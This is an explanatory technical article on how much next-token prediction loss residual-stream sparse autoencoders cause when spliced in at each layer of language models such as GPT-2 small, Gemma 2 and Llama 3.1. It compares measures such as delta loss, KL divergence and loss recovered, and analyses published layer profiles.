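# How much prediction loss residual-stream sparse autoencoders cause at each layer of a language model

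## What it means to splice a sparse autoencoder into one layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a short list of active features, then rebuilds the vector from that list. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, because a single feature often matches something a person can recognise, such as text inside quotation marks, while a single number in an activation usually does not.

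The rebuilt vector is only an approximation, so researchers test how much the error matters. They put the rebuilt vector into the language model at one layer, let the model run on, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The added loss depends on the layer. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) tested GPT-2 small, a 12-block model from OpenAI, and reported a next-token loss of about 3.3 for the intact model, 3.32 with an SAE on the embeddings and 3.57 with one just before the last block. Other groups have measured this loss in Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

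### The residual stream

All these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then runs a stack of blocks. Each block consists of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Neither layer overwrites the vector: each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any point it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Writing $x_l$ for a token's stream after $l$ blocks, one block does the following:

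$$a_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{N}(x_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = a_l + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{N}(a_l))$$

(The attention term also takes in the streams of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.)

The function $\mathrm{N}$ normalises the input that each block takes from the stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Gemma 2 also normalises each layer's output before adding it to the stream. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and applies the unembedding, the matrix that turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

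Because the stream is normalised before each attention or MLP layer, doubling the whole stream leaves the next layer's input practically unchanged. The effect of an error therefore depends on its size relative to the length of the stream vector, which tends to grow with depth.

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-block model, the neurons in earlier blocks outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. They call the stream's vector a bottleneck activation and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret. Later blocks can access what earlier blocks computed only through the stream, so anything an SAE drops from every token's stream is lost for the rest of the run.

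### The autoencoder and its three kinds of sparsity

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the stream, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A direction together with its activation is called a latent. The SAE's width is its number of latents, which is much larger than the dimension of the stream. For example, GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional stream, and Bloom's SAEs for it have 24,576 latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, typically a few dozen.

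The activation function $\sigma$ and the training loss have to keep L0 small, because the two equations don't. The suites of SAEs with published layer-by-layer results use three methods to do this.

**L1 penalty.** Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the training loss adds a charge for the sum of the activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

Raising the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ forces more latents to zero but loses more information (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Bloom trained his GPT-2 SAEs with this penalty. Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, training also reduces the activations of latents that should be active, a bias known as shrinkage.

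In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested for shrinkage in activation values by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then re-optimising only the values. In L1-trained SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if training had shrunk them. The adjustment improved both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions, but the L1-trained SAEs still did worse than the TopK SAEs the group proposed.

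A **TopK** SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. L0 is therefore $k$ by construction, and the training loss is just the squared error. An easy token gets as many latents as a hard one, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with $k = 50$, then replaced the fixed count with a threshold chosen so that 50 latents are active on average.

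**JumpReLU.** The Gemma Scope SAEs have a learned threshold $\theta$ for every latent. An activation above the threshold passes through at full size and one below it becomes zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

The number of active latents changes in jumps as the threshold $\theta$ moves, so ordinary gradients cannot be used to adjust $\theta$, and Lieberum and colleagues had to train the thresholds with approximate gradients. The thresholds let the number of active latents vary from token to token.

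Many other variants exist, but these three remain the standard reference points. For example, *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering which language a model writes in, uses them to introduce SAEs. The choice of variant affects any comparison between layers. TopK keeps L0 the same at every layer, whereas L0 varies when all layers share one L1 coefficient. In Bloom's suite, it rises from about 12 on the embeddings to 71 at layer 9, so some of the difference in loss between two layers of that suite may come from the number of active latents.

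### Splicing, step by step

Splicing means replacing the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. For a model with $L$ blocks, the procedure at depth $l$ is as follows.

1. Run the intact model on a body of text and record its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Run the same text again, but stop after $l$ blocks and take the stream $x_l$ of every token.
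3. Encode and decode each vector to get $\hat{x}_l$.
4. Put $\hat{x}_l$ in the place of $x_l$ and discard the original, including everything the SAE failed to capture.
5. Run the remaining $L - l$ blocks, the final normalisation and the unembedding on the reconstruction.
6. Compute the cross-entropy again and subtract the value from step 1.

The result is the delta loss:

$$\Delta_l = \mathrm{CE}(x_l \rightarrow \hat{x}_l) - \mathrm{CE}$$

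Plotting the added prediction loss against the layer where the autoencoder is spliced in gives the model's layer profile. Neither the language model nor the autoencoder is trained further during the test, so the model's later blocks cannot adapt to the reconstructions.

The wider of the two SAEs that He and colleagues trained at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 latents. Splicing it in raises the loss by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that increase means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 15 percent.

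Step 4 distinguishes splicing from gentler interventions that use the same SAEs. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) subtracts the contributions of selected latents from the original activation. This leaves in place the part of the stream that the SAE cannot reconstruct, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much prediction loss would rise without it.

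The averages in steps 1 and 6 depend on the choice of evaluation tokens and context length. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens, such as padding and the marker that opens a document. He and colleagues used 50 million held-out tokens. Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens. Both they and the Gemma Scope team found that activations early in a text are easier to reconstruct than later ones, so a short context probably makes an SAE look somewhat better, though Gemma Scope's measurements of delta loss by position were too noisy to show how much.

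Such details can change a result a lot. In the comments on Bloom's post, a reader who re-evaluated two of the SAEs reported a far higher loss at layer 1 than the published figure. Bloom and the reader discussed the likely causes: a different dataset, padding tokens included in the average, or activations taken from the wrong point in the model. The reader also proposed putting the original activations back through the same code to confirm that the loss returns to its normal value, a check that suits any splicing experiment.

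### Measuring the reconstruction itself

Delta loss describes the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers also report how far $\hat{x}$ lies from $x$, most often as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), or normalised MSE:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the mean every time.

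Not every published figure follows this formula. He et al. divide by the squared length of $x$, which includes the contribution of the mean, so the denominator is larger and the same error gives a smaller value. If the mean accounted for half of the average squared length, an FVU of 0.10 would be reported as 0.05. Bloom's variance figures also omitted the centring at first, although he found very similar values for the layers he recomputed. Gao et al. rescale every activation to unit length before computing the error, which stops tokens with very long vectors from dominating the average. FVU values are therefore safest to compare within one suite.

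Instead of delta loss, some papers report the share of the loss recovered relative to zeroing the activation, or the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the autoencoder.

### Layer numbers and relative depth

"Layer 8" can refer to different places in different SAE suites. Most software counts blocks from 0, so block 8 is the ninth block, and an SAE may sit at either a block's input or its output. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs for browsing, lists both kinds for GPT-2 small. Its *0-RES-JB* page places Bloom's first SAE at `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the stream before block 0, which is just the embeddings. Its *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* page places OpenAI's first SAE at `blocks.0.hook_resid_post`, the stream after block 0.

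Layer 8 in Bloom's suite therefore lies after 8 of the 12 blocks, while layer 8 in OpenAI's lies after 9, which is why Gao and colleagues describe it as three quarters of the way through the network. OpenAI's layer 8 is the same point in the model as Bloom's layer 9. Bloom's numbering stops one block short of the end, so his profile has no value for the residual stream after the last block.

Outputs are now the more common choice. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) all use them. In the last of these, "layer 3" of Pythia-70M means the residual stream after the fourth block. Converting the label to relative depth, the share of blocks run before the splice, makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of blocks.

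| Suite | Model | Label | Blocks already run | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | layer 8 | 8 of 12 | 0.67 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | layer 8 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | layer 12 | 13 of 26 | 0.50 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | layer 20 | 21 of 42 | 0.50 |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | layer 15 | 16 of 32 | 0.50 |

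The layers labeled 12, 20 and 15 are each at the exact midpoint of their model. Llama's layers 7 and 23, which He et al. also examined closely, are at one quarter and three quarters. Two models at the same relative depth have run the same share of their blocks, but they may well be at different stages of their computation.

### Size of the error and sensitivity to it

A high delta loss at some layer can have two causes. The SAE may reconstruct the stream badly there, or the rest of the model may be unusually sensitive to an error of ordinary size. FVU measures only reconstruction quality, so SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. In the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but delta loss was consistently higher for those on the stream. They conjecture that one attention or MLP output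 makes up only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it changes the input to later blocks only slightly. This pattern may not hold for other models, since He and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 the residual-stream SAEs did better than the others on delta loss as well.

Across the layers of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues also saw no clear relation between normalised MSE and the loss that splicing caused. The loss at each layer therefore does not directly show how well the SAE reconstructs activations there. It depends on both the size of the reconstruction error and how strongly that error affects the output of the remaining blocks.

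## Measures of lost prediction and how each behaves across layers

Researchers measure the damage from splicing in four ways: delta loss, KL divergence from the original predictions, loss recovered, and the pretraining compute of a model with equal loss. These measures differ in how well their values can be compared across layers.

### Delta loss

Delta loss, the increase in loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream, is the best measure for comparing layers. The intact model's loss is the same whichever layer the SAE occupies, so on the same text, the difference between two layers' delta losses equals the difference between their spliced losses. Delta loss is measured in nats (the unit of natural logarithms) per token, and a given value corresponds to the same proportional drop in the geometric mean probability of the correct token at every layer.

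Measurements of lost prediction are comparable only when they use matching text, including the same context length. Bloom and a reader got different figures for layer 1 of Bloom's model because Bloom averaged over contexts of 128 tokens and the reader averaged over longer ones. The reader reproduced Bloom's figures after cutting the contexts to 128 tokens. Comparisons between models are even weaker, because tokenizers cut text into pieces of different sizes.

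Delta loss can also be negative. Write $p$ for the intact model's probabilities, $q$ for the spliced model's and $y$ for the token that actually came next. Then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(y) - \log q(y)] = D(\mathrm{text}\,\|\,q) - D(\mathrm{text}\,\|\,p)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and "text" stands for the true distribution of next tokens. The intact model is itself an imperfect predictor. If an SAE happens to move the predictions closer to the text, the difference falls below zero.

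### KL divergence from the original predictions

KL divergence can also compare the spliced model directly with the intact one:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right]$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so it does not depend on which token actually came next. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, because the logarithm is concave.

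Suppose only two tokens are possible. The intact model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the spliced model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Delta loss is −0.18 if the first token comes next and +0.22 if the second does. KL divergence is 0.02 in both cases, which is also the average delta loss if each token comes next half the time. In general, delta loss and KL divergence would agree on average if the intact model's probabilities matched the text exactly. Where the probabilities don't match, a splice can improve some predictions and worsen others, and these effects partly cancel in delta loss, while both add to KL divergence.

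KL divergence is as comparable between layers as delta loss, since the reference $p$ is the same at every layer. Unlike delta loss, it measures how closely the spliced model's predictions match the original's, whether or not the original was right. Swapping the order of the two distributions makes little difference for small changes, but the values can diverge for large ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, puts the spliced distribution first.

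Gao and colleagues measured both KL divergence and delta loss. When they varied only the SAE's width and kept L0 fixed, normalised MSE had a clean power-law relationship with each. The relationship did not hold when they changed $k$ on a trained SAE. Because these SAEs were all at one depth, the result cannot be used to convert reconstruction error into lost prediction at another layer.

### Loss recovered and the zero-ablation baseline

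A raw delta loss gives little sense of whether an SAE is good or bad in absolute terms. Loss recovered tries to supply a scale by comparing the splice with zero ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros:

$$\mathrm{LR}_l = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero},l} - \mathrm{CE}(x_l \rightarrow \hat{x}_l)}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero},l} - \mathrm{CE}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_l}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero},l} - \mathrm{CE}}$$

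A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

If the original loss is 3.3 and the zero-ablation loss is assumed to be 12, spliced losses of 3.45 and 3.57 give loss-recovered scores of 98.3 and 96.9 percent. Both spliced losses occur in Bloom's GPT-2 suite. The second SAE increases loss 1.8 times as much as the first, but its score is only 1.4 points lower. Rounding obscures differences further, because a score printed to two decimals, such as 0.98, cannot reliably separate delta losses less than about 0.09 apart.

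The scores are so high because zeroing the residual stream increases the loss so much. It erases the identity of every token and everything that earlier blocks computed, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the text. The assumed loss of 12 is worse than the loss of 10.8 from guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

The zero-ablation baseline came from work on MLP layers, where it raises the loss much less because the rest of the stream is left intact. If zeroing one MLP output raised the loss by 0.5, an SAE with a delta loss of 0.15 would score 70 percent there, compared with 98.3 percent on the stream. In *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report that accompanies his post, Bloom warned that the score "inflates the apparent quality" of his SAEs for this reason. Replacing activations with their mean does not solve the problem, since Lieberum and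 colleagues note that this also raises the loss far more on the stream than on a single attention or MLP layer.

The denominator can also change from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the learned LayerNorm shifts and bias terms in the remaining blocks still write to the stream after it is zeroed, so the zero-ablation loss depends on which blocks remain. If that loss were 8 at the layer with a spliced loss of 3.45 and 12 at the layer with 3.57, the scores would be 96.8 and 96.9 percent. The second layer would score slightly higher even though its autoencoder adds nearly twice as much loss.

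Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have no such shifts or biases. If an evaluation zeroes the stream at every position, it stays zero through the remaining layers, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The zero-ablation loss is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size at every layer, about 11.8 for Llama 3.1, so loss recovered ranks the layers exactly as delta loss does, though its values still fall in a narrow band near 100 percent. If an evaluation leaves some positions intact, such as the marker that opens a document, the zero-ablation loss can again vary by layer.

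A changing denominator reversed a ranking in an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues. They trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and on the same model with random weights. To compare them they used a normalised KL score:

$$1 - \frac{D(P_{\mathrm{SAE}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{orig}})}{D(P_{\mathrm{ablated}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{orig}})}$$

The SAEs on the trained model scored better than those on the random model despite their higher (worse) KL divergence. A random model's predictions are close to noise, so ablation does them little damage and the score's denominator is small.

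### Compute-equivalent loss

Gao and colleagues proposed another scale: the pretraining compute that would produce a language model as weak as the spliced one. If $L(C)$ is the loss that a family of models reaches with compute $C$, the measure is the ratio $C_{\mathrm{eq}}/C$, where

$$L(C_{\mathrm{eq}}) = \mathrm{CE} + \Delta_l$$

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports both measures for an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. Loss recovered was 98.2 percent relative to zeroing the stream, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss recovered is high because even a small language model predicts far better than a model with its stream zeroed. The last part of the improvement takes most of the compute, and the reconstruction loses that part.

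The earlier example shows the same contrast if we assume that loss falls as $C^{-0.05}$, roughly the exponent in early scaling laws for language models.

| Spliced loss (intact: 3.3) | Delta loss | Loss recovered, assuming a zero-ablation loss of 12 | Equivalent compute, assuming an exponent of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 | 0.15 | 98.3% | 41% |
| 3.57 | 0.27 | 96.9% | 21% |

More compute always lowers the loss on such a curve, so within one model this measure puts the layers in the same order as delta loss. It also gives a sense of how much a given delta loss matters, which depends on the model. Under the same assumption, a delta loss of 0.15 in a model with an intact loss of 2.0 would be equivalent to training with only 24 percent of the compute.

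This measure requires a family of models trained in the same way on the same data. OpenAI had one for GPT-4, but outside researchers often have to improvise. In the comments on Bloom's post, one reader estimated that a loss increase of 0.3 is about the difference between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Someone replied that this was plausible, but that Pythia and GPT-2 use different tokenizers, the two losses come from different datasets, and no GPT-2 model smaller than GPT-2 small exists. They suggested putting SAEs into GPT-2 Medium and Large and comparing the results with the smaller models in the family.

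### How small a difference the measurements can resolve

All these measures are averages over a sample of tokens. Delta loss has less sampling noise because the intact and spliced models run on the same text, so much of the variation in the text's difficulty cancels. Its standard error is about $s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-token difference in loss and $N$ is the number of tokens.

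Karvonen and colleagues evaluate loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, about 410,000 tokens in all, and the Gemma Scope evaluation used about 2.1 million. If $s$ were 1 nat, the standard errors would be 0.0016 and 0.0007 nats. These values are optimistic because tokens from the same text are not independent. The increase in loss may also be very uneven across examples, so a small sample may include too many or too few of the badly affected ones. Another commenter on Bloom's post saw a long tail of such examples at one layer of GPT-2 small, while the loss on most examples changed little. Bloom at first suspected that his published losses came from a very small batch at the end of training, and he recomputed several of them on more data.

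*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives a rule for comparing two scores, each from a single run. If $\sigma$ is the known standard deviation between repeated runs, the scores must differ by $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\sigma$, for the difference to be significant at the 95 percent level. If the standard deviation is estimated from five runs, the multiplier rises to 3.9. With the standard error of 0.0016 above, two layers would have to differ by at least 0.004. Differences of 0.01, such as those between neighbouring middle layers in Bloom's suite, would exceed that threshold on a large sample, but they are no larger than the rounding of his figures.

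Training also adds noise. Chanin trained four SAEs of very different designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them repeatedly during training. He then divided the variation between the SAEs by the variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for both MSE and explained variance (1 minus the FVU), 10.4 for the KL score and 8.4 for the cross-entropy score. All the other metrics had lower ratios, so the basic measures of lost prediction are among the field's most dependable. KL divergence may have done slightly better than cross-entropy because it does not depend on which token came next.

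Chanin's tests compared SAEs at a single layer. When only one SAE is trained per layer, differences between layers reflect both depth and random variation between training runs, and evaluating on more text cannot separate the two.

### Comparing layers at equal sparsity or equal loss

Even with a good measure, comparing layers fairly requires SAEs with the same L0 and width. An SAE with a higher L0 can use more latents to describe each activation. Width matters because an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything with a single active latent per token. Gao and colleagues also argue that comparing reconstruction error between widths is unfair because choosing a latent from a larger set conveys more information.

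One fair comparison is therefore **delta loss at equal L0 and width**. This is easy with TopK SAEs, since $k$ sets L0 directly. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty rarely reach a chosen L0 exactly, so researchers train several per layer with different penalties and interpolate. Gao and colleagues interpolated linearly on logarithmic axes when they compared activation functions at an L0 of 128. The same method works for delta loss. If a layer has a delta loss of 0.20 at an L0 of 40 and 0.05 at an L0 of 160, the estimate at an L0 of 80 is 0.10.

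The other fair comparison fixes the damage and asks for **the L0 needed to reach it**:

$$k_l^*(\delta) = \min\{k : \Delta_l(k) \le \delta\}$$

where $\Delta_l(k)$ is the delta loss at layer $l$ with $k$ active latents. In the example, the layer needs 80 latents per token to bring delta loss down to 0.10. This form expresses the difficulty of a layer as the length of the description it needs. It works only if the trained SAEs span the target loss. It also loses its meaning as L0 approaches the dimension of the stream, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

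Either method can rank layers differently at different settings. Suppose a second layer has a delta loss of 0.16 at an L0 of 40 and 0.08 at an L0 of 160. Its delta loss is lower than the first layer's at 40 but higher at 160, and the two curves cross at an L0 of about 62. The second layer needs fewer latents than the first to reach a delta loss of 0.16 (40 against 50) but more to reach 0.10 (102 against 80). A claim that one layer is harder than another is therefore safest when it holds across a range of sparsities. Karvonen and colleagues similarly recommend comparing SAE designs at L0 values from 20 to 200.

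Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at several sparsity levels for each layer and width of Gemma 2, which allows both comparisons. Bloom's suite allows neither, because it has only one SAE per layer and L0 varies about sixfold across layers.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same target L0 values, 80 and 160, at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Averaged over the layers, the higher L0 generally reduced delta loss but had little effect on the variance explained, so measuring only reconstruction would have made the difference in sparsity seem almost harmless.

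### What recent benchmarks report

The most common benchmark, SAEBench by Karvonen and colleagues, still uses loss recovered as its main reconstruction score, although this measure is the least suited to comparing layers. SAEBench also reports KL divergence. Other papers have adopted these scores. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses both the normalised cross-entropy score and KL divergence, and *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses the cross-entropy score. In his audit, Chanin recommends that researchers keep reporting the core scores by default.

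| Source | Measures of lost prediction | Residual-stream layers |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Loss recovered, KL divergence | Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M; for Gemma Scope, layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model |
| Chanin | Cross-entropy and KL scores | Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Delta loss | Every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B |

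SAEBench was designed to compare SAEs at the same layer, where loss recovered and delta loss give the same ranking because the denominator of loss recovered is the same for every SAE. Comparing SAEs across layers requires first converting its scores back to delta loss, by multiplying $1 - \mathrm{LR}_l$ by the zero-ablation loss minus the intact loss at that layer.

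## GPT-2 small layer by layer, and the single depth measured in GPT-4

Two 2024 sweeps, one by Joseph Bloom and one by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, gave the first full layer profiles of GPT-2 small. In both, replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction increases prediction loss least near the embeddings and most near the output. Between layers 4 and 9, the increase hardly changes in Bloom's sweep but grows with each layer in OpenAI's.

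### Bloom's twelve autoencoders

Bloom trained his 12 SAEs, each with 24,576 latents, with an L1 coefficient of 0.00008 on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. He kept the width fixed on purpose, so that differences between the SAEs would reflect the layers. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives these results, where the layer number equals the number of blocks already run:

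| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Latents alive | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.7 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.8 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.8 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.1 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.6 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.3 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.5 | 100% | 3.45 |
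| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.8 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 | 100% | 3.57 |

(The post's summary puts L0 at 5 in the first layer, which conflicts with the 12.2 in its own table.)

The loss rises by 0.16 from layer 0 to layer 3, and 0.11 of that comes between layers 2 and 3. It then drops to 3.44 and stays within 0.01 of that through layer 9. It rises by 0.07 and then 0.05 over the next two layers, reaching 3.57.

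Bloom gives the intact model's loss only as 3.3, so the true value could be anywhere from 3.25 to 3.35. Delta loss could then be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.07 at layer 0 and from 0.22 to 0.32 at layer 11. The rounding shifts delta loss by the same amount at every layer, so it doesn't affect the differences between layers.

A later measurement narrows the range. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin and Yu (2026) re-evaluated Bloom's layer 6 SAE on OpenWebText in 128-token windows and found a delta loss of 0.142. Subtracting that from Bloom's spliced loss of 3.44 gives a baseline of 3.298. Their text sample and handling of special tokens may differ from his, but 3.30 looks like a reasonable working value. With that baseline, delta loss ranges from 0.02 at layer 0 to 0.27 at layer 11. The smallest values remain uncertain, because an error of 0.01 in the baseline would change delta loss at layer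 0 by half.

The unexplained variance grows from 0.85 percent at layer 0 to 8.9 percent at layer 10, then falls to 6.7 percent at layer 11, even though the prediction loss is highest there. The layer 7 autoencoder leaves slightly more variance unexplained than the layer 11 autoencoder, but splicing it in gives a loss 0.12 nats lower.

Bloom also had to correct the post. SAE training tends to leave some dead latents, which never activate, and he had used ghost gradients to revive them. This technique adds a loss term that trains dead latents to fit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Within a day of publication, someone found that the code mistakenly applied ReLU before the exponential function in that term. A dead latent has a negative input, which ReLU turns into zero, so its encoder weights received no gradient from the term. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the SAEs were still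 quite good. The later layers had few dead latents mainly because he had reduced the total number of latents, not because ghost gradients had worked.

The bug may still have affected how the loss changes with depth, because the dead latents are mostly in the early layers. Between 14 and 20 percent of latents are dead at layers 0 to 3, and none are dead from layer 6 on. With working ghost gradients, the early SAEs would probably have had more usable latents and a lower loss, which would make the rise with depth steeper.

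### OpenAI's sweep

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after the attention layer and after the MLP layer in each block. They report that delta loss and KL divergence "get strictly worse with layer", so their profile has no bump at layer 3 and no plateau. Their profile also extends one block deeper than Bloom's. They published these results as a plot, without a table of values.

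The paper does not state the $k$ or the width used for that plot. A companion plot of other SAE quality measures by layer uses $k = 32$ and 32,768 latents. The loss profile may well come from the same SAEs, but its absolute values are hard to compare with those from other work without knowing $k$ and the width.

Normalised MSE, by contrast, is lowest in the early layers, gets worse through most of the network and improves at the end. According to the paper's text, the improvement comes at the final layer, but according to the plot's caption, it comes at the last two. Bloom's results support the caption, because variance explained has already recovered at his layer 11, which is the second-to-last point of OpenAI's sweep. Either way, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs at the final layers can have a better normalised MSE than those at earlier layers and still damage the predictions more. Bloom's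 table shows the same pattern with a different type of SAE, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training method.

In the sweep, early layers also needed noticeably more tokens to converge than later ones, although the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two across locations. Bloom trained every layer on the same 300 million tokens, so his early SAEs may have been further from convergence than his late ones. This is another reason to suspect that his profile understates the rise with depth.

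### Did extra latents pay for the plateau?

The two sweeps differ most obviously in sparsity. If OpenAI used one $k$ throughout, L0 was the same at every layer. In Bloom's suite, L0 more than doubles between layers 4 and 9, from 33 to 71, probably because a fixed L1 coefficient has less effect on sparsity as activations grow. The extra active features may therefore keep the loss flat even as the layers get harder to reconstruct. At layer 10, L0 falls to 54 and the loss rises by 0.07.

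This explanation is an inference from the table. Neither group tested it, but measurements on another model give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Pythia-160M has 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional stream, like GPT-2 small. At its layer 8, Yin and Yu evaluated L1-trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and found a delta loss of 0.728 at an L0 of 44 and 0.404 at an L0 of 122. Between those two points, delta loss is proportional to about $\mathrm{L0}^{-0.58}$. If that held at every layer of GPT-2 small, Bloom's delta losses could be converted to a common L0 of 33, the value at layer 4:

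$$\Delta_l(33) \approx \Delta_l \left(\frac{\mathrm{L0}_l}{33}\right)^{0.58}$$

| Layer in Bloom's suite | L0 | Delta loss, with a baseline of 3.30 | Estimated delta loss at an L0 of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 65 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 71 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 54 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 59 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

After the adjustment, the plateau becomes a slope, the bump at layer 3 shrinks by about half, and the profile looks a lot like OpenAI's. The individual numbers are uncertain because the exponent comes from two SAEs at one layer of a different model and could vary with depth. TopK SAEs at the same layer of Pythia-160M give an exponent of about 0.69, which would make the slope even steeper.

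The rest of the bump may be chance, since there is only one SAE per layer. Yin and Yu took Bloom's layer 6 SAE, gave it an activation function with trainable coefficients and trained it further. Its delta loss fell from 0.142 to 0.101 at almost the same L0, while its squared reconstruction error fell by only 3 percent. The 0.041 decrease in delta loss is as large as the drop from layer 3 to layer 4 in the original table, so small differences in how well each SAE happened to train could produce a bump of this size.

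The shrinkage caused by L1 training may also have contributed to the rise. A commenter on Bloom's post observed that the reconstructed vectors are shorter than the originals, and that the gap is larger in later layers. The commenter suggested freezing the encoder and retraining only the decoder or the scale of the latents, which would show how much of the loss in later layers comes from shrinkage.

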